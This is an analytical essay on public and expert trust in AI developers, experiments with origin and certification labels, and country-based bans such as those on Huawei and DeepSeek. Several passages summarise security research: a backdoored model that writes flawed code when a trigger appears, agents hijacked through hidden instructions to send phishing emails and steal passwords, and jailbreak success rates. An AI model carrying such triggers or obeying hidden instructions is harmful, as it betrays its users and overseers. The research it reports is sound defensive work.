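In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of the American public. The experts were far more enthusiastic about AI, but they trusted its developers hardly any more than the public did. According to eWeek, 55% of the experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. One expert told Pew that companies have a great deal of responsibility but give it little weight when deciding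 what to pursue and how quickly to release it.

Many experts also lacked confidence in government. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that neither the experts nor the public trusted companies to govern themselves or the government to govern them. In Pew's 2026 figures, reported by The Next Web, the share of the public lacking confidence in companies was again 59%.

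University College London surveyed a larger and more international group of researchers in the summer of 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 of them. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. A majority thought the technology industry played too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. Only about a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Researchers were also much less keen on government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education, which fits the low trust in militaries five years earlier.

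None of these answers directly measures trust. A researcher could hold developers responsible for harm and still trust them to avoid it. The view that industry has too much influence is closer to distrust, but a university researcher might also hold it because she wants more influence herself.

These researchers seldom named distrust of companies as their greatest worry about AI. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them for their greatest worry, 3.9% of answers concerned the concentration of power, 3.2% the profit motive, 2.1% technology companies and 0.2% geopolitics. Misuse by other people was a more common answer than anything about the developers. The question allowed only one worry, so the results would not show a researcher's distrust of Chinese or American companies if that researcher worried more about misinformation.

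The survey's full report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that researchers and the public disagreed about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. The Alan Turing Institute (2023) had earlier asked people in Britain the same question. People who agree that companies need oversight may therefore still disagree about who should provide it.

The most recent of these surveys concerns power more than trust. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, collected 362 responses from foreign-policy experts between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that only 5% believed domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. Nearly 70% expected frontier laboratories to gain more political leverage from AI than any other non-state actor. Their companion article,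 *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, reports that 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states. The respondents also feared regulatory capture, in which companies come to control the officials meant to oversee them.

Someone who expects a company to become more powerful does not necessarily trust it less. But fear of regulatory capture can affect trust in governments, because an expert who thinks a regulator has good intentions may still doubt that it can stay independent of companies with more money and technical skill.

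### Who counts as an expert

These surveys define expertise differently. Zhang and colleagues chose authors from two selective conferences. The London survey invited people who had posted papers in four areas of computer science. Some of them were scientists from other fields who use AI or social scientists who study it. Among the CFR respondents who described their work, only 17% gave AI or computer science research as their main field. More of them rated themselves familiar with international relations (73%) than with the technical side of AI (39%).

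No single background covers everything needed to judge whether a developer can be trusted. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that the people they surveyed are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Similarly, a machine-learning researcher can tell whether a company's technical claims are plausible, which helps in judging its ability, but may know no more than a careful newspaper reader about how a government could compel the company to hand over data. A specialist in Chinese law could understand those government powers but be unable to assess the technical claims.

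Changing who is in the sample can reverse a headline result. In the CFR survey, 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with two or three actors, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. But 41% of those who gave their age were 65 or older, and 32% of that group expected concentration, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49 and 53% of those aged 50 to 64. Without the oldest group, about 57% would have expected concentration. The overall result therefore depended on how many older experts replied, though this doesn't show that the younger experts are right.

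Gender may matter in a similar way. In Pew's sample, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States. In the London survey, 81% of respondents were men. Pew's question measured optimism about AI rather than trust in its developers, but the gap is large enough to justify checking whether men and women also differ on trust.

### People who didn't answer

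Low response rates are a problem if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In the 2019 survey, 17% of those invited responded, and they scored the EU 1.25 points above the US military. For the two to have been level among everyone invited, the other 83% would have had to prefer the military by about 0.26 points (0.17 × 1.25 ÷ 0.83), which is possible but unlikely. The EU's lead over the UN was only 0.24 points, and would have disappeared if non-respondents preferred the UN by 0.05 points. The broad ranking is therefore much more reliable than the order of actors with similar scores.

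The London researchers invited 99,516 people. They give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited. They acknowledge that people who care about such questions were probably more likely to take part. A large sample doesn't correct this bias.

Language may also distort the results. The London survey was only in English and went to people who had published in English. A quarter of those who gave their country worked in the United States and 8% in China. In the CFR's survey, 84% of respondents were based in North America. Since researchers' trust varied with where they had studied, the missing Chinese experts could well rate Chinese developers differently. None of these surveys can support the claim that experts worldwide trust American companies more than Chinese ones.

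### Rating one's own employer

Some experts work for the companies they are judging. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, experts at universities were much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. Self-interest is an obvious explanation, since employees may own shares in the company or dislike thinking that their work does harm. But people who distrust AI companies are also less likely to join one, so the gap could exist before anyone is hired. Employees also see internal tests and safety discussions that outsiders don't, so some of their confidence may be justified.

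University researchers are not neutral either. Many compete with companies for staff and computing power, or depend on them for funding.

Employment made little difference on some specific questions. In the London survey, 47% of academic researchers and 43% of those in industry thought companies should need explicit permission from creators to train on their work. Industry researchers were, however, more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Working for a company may affect researchers' general confidence in the industry more than their opinion of a particular rule, although the training-data question doesn't show what they think of their own employer. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2019 survey and asking employees of each laboratory to rate their own company and its competitors.

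## How labels of origin and certification change people's judgement

A poll can show that people trust one country's AI models less than another's, but not why. Respondents may have tried both and found one worse, or they may dislike the country. Even experienced users' answers mix the effect of origin with differences in quality, price and what the models refuse to discuss. To isolate the effect of origin, researchers can give everyone the same system and tell a randomly chosen half that it is American and the other half that it is Chinese. Because the labels are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the label is the likely cause.

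### One chatbot introduced as American or Chinese

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) reports an experiment with 403 American adults. Each participant first rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. They then read a description of a newly released language model. The wording was identical except that some participants read about "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, and the others about "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese company. After rating their trust in the model, they debated the statement with it for three rounds and rated their agreement again. Both groups were talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's starting position.

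The researchers based their trust questions on ability, benevolence and integrity, Mayer and colleagues' three factors of trustworthiness. Participants who thought the model was benevolent nearly always thought it had integrity too, so the researchers combined these two factors into "human-like trust", which is roughly trust in the model's intentions. "Functionality trust" is trust in its competence.

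Trust in the model's intentions was 0.26 standard deviations lower under the Chinese label than under the American one, a small effect by the usual conventions. The average person in the American-label group was more trusting than about 60% of the Chinese-label group. Trust in the model's competence was practically the same under both labels.

After the debate, people had moved towards the chatbot's position, from an average of 25.4 to 35.8 on the 100-point scale. Some of that shift may not be persuasion, because people who start towards one end of a scale tend to drift back towards the middle when they answer again, and no group answered twice without a debate to show how large this drift was. But the drift should be about the same in both groups, so it shouldn't bias the comparison between labels.

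Liu and colleagues predicted that the Chinese label would make the chatbot less persuasive, but it made no detectable difference. A small study can miss a real effect, so they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a set margin. Their margin was 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect, and the difference between labels fell within it (p = 0.037). A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no difference" by about 12 to 1.

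The margin of 0.28 standard deviations is fairly generous. The average shift was 10.4 points, or 0.59 standard deviations, so the margin is about 5 points, nearly half the shift. The test makes it unlikely that the Chinese label halved the chatbot's influence, but it could have missed a reduction of a quarter. Another model, GPT-5.5, also rated the position expressed in each of the participants' 1,209 messages, without being shown which label the participant had seen. By these ratings, the shifts under the two labels were equivalent within a narrower margin of 0.20. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin.

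Other results were less conclusive. Participants rated the two versions about equally objective after the debate, but the equivalence test narrowly failed. They made slightly fewer counter-arguments against the "Chinese" model, the opposite of what the researchers expected, but the data established neither a difference nor equivalence. The sample was too small for equivalence tests within each topic, and the Bayes factor for the surveillance debate was only 3.5 to 1.

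The researchers excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the model's name or country, so the results describe people who had noticed the label, which many users of a real product might not do. The final groups had 181 people under the American label and 222 under the Chinese one. If the exclusions removed more people from one group than the other, the groups may not have been fully comparable.

Both brands in the experiment were fictional, so participants had no record to judge. A user who has read about DeepSeek's record may react to much more than a country's name. The chatbot was polite throughout, and neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones. An American might be more suspicious of a Chinese model arguing about Taiwan, because she could see what China would gain by persuading her. The experiment also lasted only three rounds, which left little time for suspicion to build,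 and it took place in one country.

### Why lower trust might not reduce persuasion

Liu and colleagues suggest that people treat a chatbot as a tool, so its perceived competence matters more than its perceived motives. Another possible reason is that people can judge an argument without trusting whoever makes it. A user can weigh a chatbot's argument that surveillance prevents attacks, but she has only the developer's word that it won't store her medical records. Persuasion may therefore be one of the outcomes least affected by distrust of a developer's intentions. The experiment didn't test whether participants would share private data.

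A larger experiment, with 2,610 people, also found that labels changed people's opinions more than they changed the system's influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear. A plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect on how people saw it. Warnings about its flattery or the effects of that flattery lowered moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had only a limited effect on how susceptible people were to its advice. The labels described the chatbot's behaviour rather than its origin, so the study supports the general pattern but does not confirm the result about nationality.

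### Chinese users and two real products

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025, all of whom had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. On a five-point scale, they rated DeepSeek higher than ChatGPT by 0.26 points (0.38 standard deviations) on emotional trust, which included willingness to share their feelings with the model, and by 0.08 points (0.13 standard deviations) on reliability.

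The gaps depended on how much respondents trusted Chinese institutions, including the government's handling of AI. The table uses figures from Huang and colleagues to compare people one standard deviation below and above the average in institutional trust.

| | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust, low institutional trust | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| Emotional trust, high institutional trust | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
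| Judged reliability, low institutional trust | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Judged reliability, high institutional trust | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |

People who trusted Chinese institutions more also trusted ChatGPT more. Trust in the Chinese state can't easily explain this, and some of these people may just be more trusting in general. But the difference in trust was larger for DeepSeek than for ChatGPT, so a general tendency to trust doesn't explain the whole pattern.

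The survey can't show that DeepSeek's nationality caused its advantage, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different products. DeepSeek may write better Chinese, and mainland users often need a workaround to reach ChatGPT. The respondents were also mostly young. But in both the survey and the American experiment, origin, or something that goes with it, was more closely related to feelings about a model and its intentions than to opinions of its competence.

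### Two preliminary studies

Origin may have a stronger effect on what people want their government to do. *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, a conference poster by Zhang and Zu, reports a pilot with 199 Americans. Participants read about a technology, such as an AI model, and said whether the government should restrict or encourage its use. Foreign ownership lowered support for encouraging its use by 0.58 points, about half a standard deviation, while the technology's sophistication made almost no difference.

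This result is fragile, because the estimate for foreign ownership fell to 0.39 points and lost statistical significance in a second version of the analysis. The poster's results for friendly countries are also inconsistent. Technology from friendly countries gets more support than technology from competitors in the table of averages, but the statistical model has the opposite sign, so the pilot can't show whether an ally's AI would fare better than a rival's. The main study is to have 2,200 participants in each of the United States and China.

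*One Schema, Two Verdicts*, so far a seminar abstract from the University of Hong Kong, describes an experiment closer to the American one that attributes the same model to the participants' own country, a rival power or an international open-source community. The abstract's conclusion is that people judge AI by the geopolitical identity it represents as well as its capabilities. It gives no figures or sample sizes, so this conclusion is hard to weigh against the American results. The open-source label is useful because it could show whether people object to a rival country or just prefer their own.

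### What certification labels do

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments on labels certifying that an AI system is trustworthy. In the first, 128 people, mostly in Germany, imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system called MyJob to evaluate applications. Half saw a certification label. On a seven-point scale, the label raised trust in the system's competence by 0.95 points and emotional trust, which covered its benevolence and integrity, by 0.84.

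The second experiment, with 232 people, compared no label, a simple label and a label listing seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The simple label raised trust in competence by 2.06 points and the detailed one by 2.63. The simple label's effect was about twice as large as in the first experiment, although the scenario was the same. Both experiments recruited volunteers through social media and messages, and neither gives a reliable estimate of how much a label would affect the general public.

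The third experiment provides better evidence, because its 846 participants roughly matched the British population in age, gender and ethnicity. The detailed label raised trust in competence from 4.27 to 5.06 and emotional trust from 3.75 to 4.69. The effect was about the same for systems that recommended music as for those that judged job applications. But the comparison probably overstates the label's effect, because the other participants read that their system had not received one. A real website usually wouldn't mention that a label was missing.

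Participants who had just seen a certified system also rated an uncertified one 0.3 points lower for competence than participants who had seen no certificate, and they were less willing to use it. A certificate for one developer can therefore reduce trust in another, even if the other developer's system has not changed.

Other experiments on labels have had mixed results. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" made the AI seem more benevolent but didn't significantly change how people judged particular driving scenarios. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study that found trust labels increased trust and another that found no evidence of an increase. A suggested explanation is that labels work best on moderately trustworthy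 systems and have less effect on those at either extreme.

### What makes people trust an AI company

People may want to know how an AI developer behaves as well as whether its system is certified. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked 600 people in Singapore to rate short descriptions of imaginary companies. The descriptions varied five features, each with three versions, which gave 243 combinations. Each person rated 40 of them, and the researchers discarded the first 13 ratings as practice.

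Compared with a company that followed only its own internal code, one that followed national standards scored 0.47 points higher, and one that followed international standards scored 0.62 points higher. Most of the benefit came from having any outside standard, and making it international added only 0.15. This is mildly encouraging for shared standards, though the participants weren't comparing standards from rival countries.

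Openness and attention to the public mattered more. Fully explaining how the technology worked added 1.82 points compared with giving no explanation. Seeing the technology's benefits for society and listening to customers added 1.52 compared with doing neither. Handling a variety of complex environments, the study's measure of reliability, added only 0.14, perhaps because participants assumed the technology would work well enough for their own needs.

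These results show which qualities people say they value when a description presents them as fact. Participants were told that a company "provides full explanations", but they never saw an explanation or had to decide whether to believe one. The study also left out certification because experts had advised that it still lacked practical meaning.

### Whether a certificate could offset distrust of origin

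The most direct test would vary origin and certification in the same experiment. None of these studies did, and we know of no other that did, though one may exist.

In the British sample, the label raised emotional trust by about 0.8 standard deviations, three times the 0.26 gap in trust in intentions between "American" and "Chinese" models in a separate result. But the British participants read about a system with no stated nationality, so the comparison doesn't show how well a label would offset distrust of a developer's country. People who distrust the country might also doubt the developer's certificate, and labels might therefore do least for the systems people distrust most.

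An experiment with four randomly assigned groups could largely settle whether a certificate can replace trust in a model's origin. All four groups would use the same model, presented as American or Chinese, with or without a certificate. Researchers would subtract the Chinese version's average trust score from the American version's to get the origin penalty, once without certificates and once with them. If the penalty disappeared when both versions were certified, the certificate would have taken the place of trust in origin. If it stayed the same, the certificate might have raised trust in both versions, but it would have left the distrust of origin intact.

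Suppose the penalty for Chinese origin is 0.26 standard deviations and a certificate adds 0.5 to either model's score. A certified Chinese model would then score 0.24 higher than an uncertified American one. But if every developer had to meet the same standard, both models would be certified and the American one would again lead by 0.26. Researchers therefore need to compare two certified models to find out what a shared standard would do.

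The experiment would have to be large. With four equal groups and N people in total, the standard error of the change in the penalty is 4/√N standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a change of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, N must be about (11.2/d)². Detecting the complete removal of a 0.26 penalty would take nearly 1,900 people, and detecting a halving would take about 7,400, both far more than the 403 people in the whole debate experiment.

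The researchers should also vary who issues the certificate. The British label came from an unnamed foundation using criteria proposed by a European Commission expert group. The certifier's origin may matter as much as the developer's. An American might accept a Chinese model if a European body certified it but reject it if a Chinese body did. A good experiment would measure trust in intentions and competence separately, then give participants a real choice, such as whether to upload a private document. It would also need to run in several countries and include some real brands alongside the fictional ones.

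### Telling users where a model comes from

Liu and colleagues conclude that labels naming the developer's country may, on their own, offer weak protection against foreign influence through chatbots. Their evidence supports this for a polite chatbot discussing topics in which its supposed country has no obvious stake. A government worried about covert persuasion probably shouldn't rely on labels alone to make users resist it.

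A disclosure rule could still help people decide whether to use a model. The experiment assigned each participant a chatbot, so it couldn't measure how many would have chosen a different one. Polls give some reason to doubt that many would, since many people already use models they distrust. But a law firm choosing where to send clients' files may care a great deal about which government could demand them.

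Origin labels could also make people trust a domestic model too easily. The experiment had no unlabelled chatbot, so the gap in trust might have arisen because the Chinese label made people warier, the American label reassured them, or both. If the American label accounted for much of the gap, a disclosure rule would help an American developer with bad intentions seem benevolent.

A label may also be more useful if it states who runs the model, where they store data and which governments can demand access, instead of the model's country of origin. If an American company runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers in Ohio, a "made in China" label does not show users who can read their messages. The flattery experiment gives some support for specific labels, because its warnings changed opinions while its plain AI notice did not. Nobody appears to have tested whether a fuller origin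 label would change what people do.

A certificate could act as an origin label. If a government let only domestic developers apply for its certificate, foreign models would lack it no matter how safe they were. The British results suggest that people who had seen certified domestic models would trust the foreign ones less.

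## Rules based on a developer's country

A government that distrusts a developer's country can go further than labelling the developer's products and forbid its own staff, its contractors or everyone in its territory to use them. Officials begin with a concern about what a company might do under pressure from its government, such as spying. They then choose a legal test of which products count as foreign and restrict the products that meet it. The test has to use facts that officials can look up, such as where the company has its headquarters or who owns its shares, and these may be a poor guide to how the company would behave.

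### The Huawei precedent

Several governments went through these steps with Huawei, a Chinese company that was a leading supplier of equipment for 5G mobile networks. In August 2018 Australia warned network operators against suppliers that a foreign government was likely to direct in ways that conflicted with Australian law. The guidance named no company or country, but it shut out Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE. Australia didn't need to show that anything was wrong with Huawei's equipment, because it objected to orders that Huawei might receive later.

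The United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019. A 2020 law then required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to keep a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. According to an FCC notice, the regulator must list equipment once the responsible security agencies have determined that it poses such a risk. The FCC doesn't run its own technical test. American measures cut off Huawei's access to Google and Android and nearly bankrupted ZTE, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

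Britain tried inspecting Huawei's code before it banned the company's 5G equipment. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre, overseen by British officials, to examine the code. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in Huawei's software engineering and could give only limited assurance about the risks. The officials did not think that the Chinese state had caused the defects. In July 2020 Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. New American export controls prompted the ban, because they would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers and leave the inspectors unable to vouch for the resulting equipment.

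### The restrictions on DeepSeek

American officials began banning DeepSeek in January 2025, the month it released its R1 model. Texas was the first state to ban it, and BGR's *These US States Have Outlawed DeepSeek* counts at least 17 with some form of government ban. The Pentagon's information-systems agency and NASA also banned it in January, and the Commerce Department followed in March. These bans apply to government devices and networks. BGR found no law that stops American companies or private citizens from using DeepSeek on their own.

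The broadest American rule dates from 26 July 2026. The Secretary of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies that day to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026). The department did not publish the order until 19 October. The order also covers third-party products developed using DeepSeek's models, and ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports that it binds contractors, subcontractors and agencies such as the Treasury. Agencies can apply for exceptions. The department has no power over the military or the intelligence services, as Khaleej Times' *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by government agencies* (2026) notes, but both already had their own restrictions.

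The order's main ground is that DeepSeek keeps its servers in China, where intelligence agencies have broad legal authority to access private companies' systems. Officials and contractors could therefore expose sensitive information to the Chinese state by typing it into a prompt, and account details could help identify them. The department added that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and that researchers had found critical flaws in the iPhone app. The malware is only a suspicion, and an American company's app could have the same flaws.

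Abroad, Belgium, Italy and Taiwan have barred officials from using DeepSeek, while Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands have restricted its use by civil servants, according to Cybernews. Australia and South Korea also keep it off government systems, ITPro reports. In response to the October announcement, China's foreign ministry said it opposes stretching the concept of national security and politicising technology.

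### Laws that compel companies

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. How far this duty extends is disputed. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, argued in a 2018 declaration for Huawei that Chinese law did not oblige manufacturers to plant backdoors. Critics reply that the wording matters less than whether a company could refuse a state request, since no independent court would protect a company that did.

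American law also reaches data that American companies hold on foreigners. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a provider that receives a valid warrant must hand over data it controls even if the server is in another country. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, gave intelligence agencies the power to compel American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. A secret court approves the general procedures each year but not each target. These laws deal mainly with access to data, so they give less reason to fear that a government will order a company to alter its product than China's vaguer duty does. That difference may not matter to someone worried only about confidentiality.

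Europeans have acted on this worry. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of section 702. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been replacing Microsoft's office software with open-source programs. France uses a scheme called SecNumCloud to certify cloud services as safe from foreign law.

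### Tests of jurisdiction and ownership

SecNumCloud allows shareholders from outside the EU to hold no more than 24% of a provider individually and 39% together. These limits apply to the company that runs the service, so a French company can qualify while running Google's software. The American order on DeepSeek applies based on who developed the model, so it bans software built on DeepSeek's models even if an American company runs it in the United States.

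Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two other American approaches. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned the antivirus products of a single company, Kaspersky, regardless of how well they worked, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and antivirus software has deep access to a user's computer. A January 2025 rule on connected vehicles instead defined a type of technology and banned it from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. The second method is harder to evade by founding a new company, but it also applies to suppliers that no official has examined.

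Another test is whether a company has links to the state. The Department of Defense (2026) publishes a list of "Chinese military companies", which in June included the security firm Qihoo 360 because of its affiliation with China's industry ministry. Diplomacy may influence such lists. The government withdrew an earlier version on 13 February, weeks before a possible visit by President Trump to Beijing, according to *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026). The timing doesn't prove that the trip was the reason, but a sudden change in the companies' ownership is an unlikely explanation.

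Developers set limits of this kind on their customers too. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not offer its models, such as China. It argued that such firms might have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services wherever their subsidiaries operated. Whether a company exceeds the limit can depend on whether indirect ownership is measured by economic share or by control. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a Singaporean holding company, which owns 60% of a start-up in London. The Chinese company's economic share in the start-up is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, which is below the limit. But it controls the holding company, and through it the start-up, so the start-up is Chinese-owned if ownership is measured by control.

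### Why a country test can be reasonable

The case for such rules is strongest when a government is buying for itself. By Coleman's condition, a buyer with little to gain and much to lose has to be very sure of a developer. An agency that can buy an American model of similar quality gains little from choosing DeepSeek. If the gain is 1 unit and the loss from a leak is 99, the agency would need to be more than 99% sure that using DeepSeek won't cause a leak, and nobody outside the company has evidence that good. Even an agency that considers DeepSeek honest could doubt it this much, because the Chinese government might give the company an order that it could neither refuse nor disclose.

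Testing a model may not reveal whether its developer has hidden harmful behaviour in it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. An outsider who doesn't know the trigger has to find it by chance. If it occurs in one prompt in a million, 10,000 random test prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. The security company CrowdStrike found something that resembles a trigger in DeepSeek-R1. According to Just Security, prompts on topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive raised the likelihood of severe weaknesses in the model's code by up to 50%. The result doesn't show that anyone planned this, since it could be an accidental effect of training the model to avoid those topics.

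A country test can't detect hidden behaviour in a model either. It excludes developers whose government has a motive to plant such behaviour, which is a cruder protection but requires no laboratory testing.

A test based on the developer's country should also be quick, though the DeepSeek order came 18 months after R1's release, and agencies had it for 12 weeks before the public did. Testing the model itself can be fast too, but indecision delays either kind of rule. A former State Department official writing in Just Security saw government scientists test R1 within a week, and the results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

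### What the American evaluations found

The scientists worked for what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's best-known report on Chinese models, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (NIST, September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. CAISI then evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026). In July 2026 it published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* and, with its British counterpart, UK AISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

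| Model | Capability | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind the best US model on almost every benchmark | R1-0528 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker; met 94% of harmful requests under a jailbreak (US models 8%) | Four times as many misleading party narratives as US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Below leading US models | Not covered | Matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
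| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind the US frontier | Not covered | Not covered |
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older | Never hijacked by public attacks; answered more sensitive biology questions than US models | Not covered |
| Kimi K3 (cyber only) | Reached step 17 of 32 in a simulated attack (best US models 28.5) | Did not refuse offensive tasks | Not covered |

Hijacking an AI agent means hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email, so that it works for the attacker. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

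The "four times" figure for party narratives is relative to a low rate in American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports rates for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models. CAISI later used a larger set of questions, so its figures for Kimi K2 can't be compared directly with these.

*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025), one of the harshest criticisms of the first report, calls it a political hit piece. Hartford builds uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his objections are sound: the report found no backdoor or spyware, outsiders can't reproduce results from private benchmarks, and CAISI did not test American models for an American slant. He is wrong that the report compared DeepSeek with no other open model, since one of the four American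 models, gpt-oss, is open.

The framing also damaged the report's credibility. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called DeepSeek "adversary AI" and said American AI dominates. The evaluators answer to a department that promotes American industry. This gives other governments a reason to want their own results, though it doesn't make the American ones wrong. Britain's role in the Kimi K3 assessment is useful for that reason, but Britain is hardly neutral.

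The evaluations also sometimes compare different kinds of product. In the July 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without whatever protections Z.ai adds to its online service, but tested the closed American models with their companies' extra filters switched on. This comparison is fair for a business choosing between downloading GLM-5.2 and subscribing to Claude, but it favours the American models when used to compare Chinese and American training.

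### Which findings concern origin

Cost is a matter of product quality, and a developer's relative cost can change while its country stays the same. In September 2025, an American reference model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

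Resistance to attack also varies too much between Chinese models to be a simple effect of nationality. CAISI tried the best of 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded, although a system that generated new attacks defeated it sooner than it defeated the closed American models. GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an attack step by step without stating a malicious purpose. A company worried about hijacking would learn more from these tests than from the developer's country.

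The political slant of Chinese models probably comes from their origin, because Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold official values. It remains when someone downloads a model and runs it elsewhere, but it varies by model and language. Just Security's article claims that CAISI found the slant growing stronger with every new Chinese model in Mandarin, English and other languages, whereas CAISI itself described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The slant may hardly matter to an agency that wants help with spreadsheets, but it would matter to a school choosing a history tutor.

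None of these tests addresses the main reason for the Homeland Security order, which was the Chinese state's access to data on DeepSeek's servers. CAISI ran the models on its own machines and didn't query the Chinese companies' services. Benchmark scores can't show whether a company would pass data to its government.

### Where country is the wrong test

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without sending data to its developer. Hartford accuses American officials of conflating this with using DeepSeek's own app, which is a good objection to the October order's reasoning about data. But running a model this way doesn't make it harmless, as Hartford suggests it does, because an agent built on the model may be able to send emails or change code, and hidden behaviour could work through those permissions. The stronger reply to him therefore concerns what the model might do with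 access to other systems, and officials could reduce some of that risk by limiting the access.

A test based on the developer's country becomes coarse when it extends to other companies' products, as it does under the third-party clause. According to Just Security, the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. A clause like the one for DeepSeek is meant to stop a banned model from returning under another name, but a contractor may not know which models its suppliers used. Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that such requirements need to be clear and technically enforceable. A ban also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

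Just Security proposes that the government test models of every origin against published standards and restrict those that fail. This would make restrictions easier to defend to allies and in court. Testing wouldn't solve the Kaspersky problem, however, because a developer can receive a secret order after its model has passed every test. This matters less for a downloaded model, because its weights don't change after the download. A rule based on the developer's country is therefore more justified for services that a foreign company continues to run and update.

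Bans also invite retaliation. In 2023, after years of American restrictions on Chinese technology, China barred operators of its critical infrastructure from buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker. A ban on government use costs the banned company little and gives China less reason to retaliate than a market-wide ban. Bans become more costly as they extend to more goods and services. The FCC scheduled a vote for 29 October on barring Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market, and Business Standard's *US bans Chinese AI firm DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026) reports that 82% of American electronics went through such testing in China last year.

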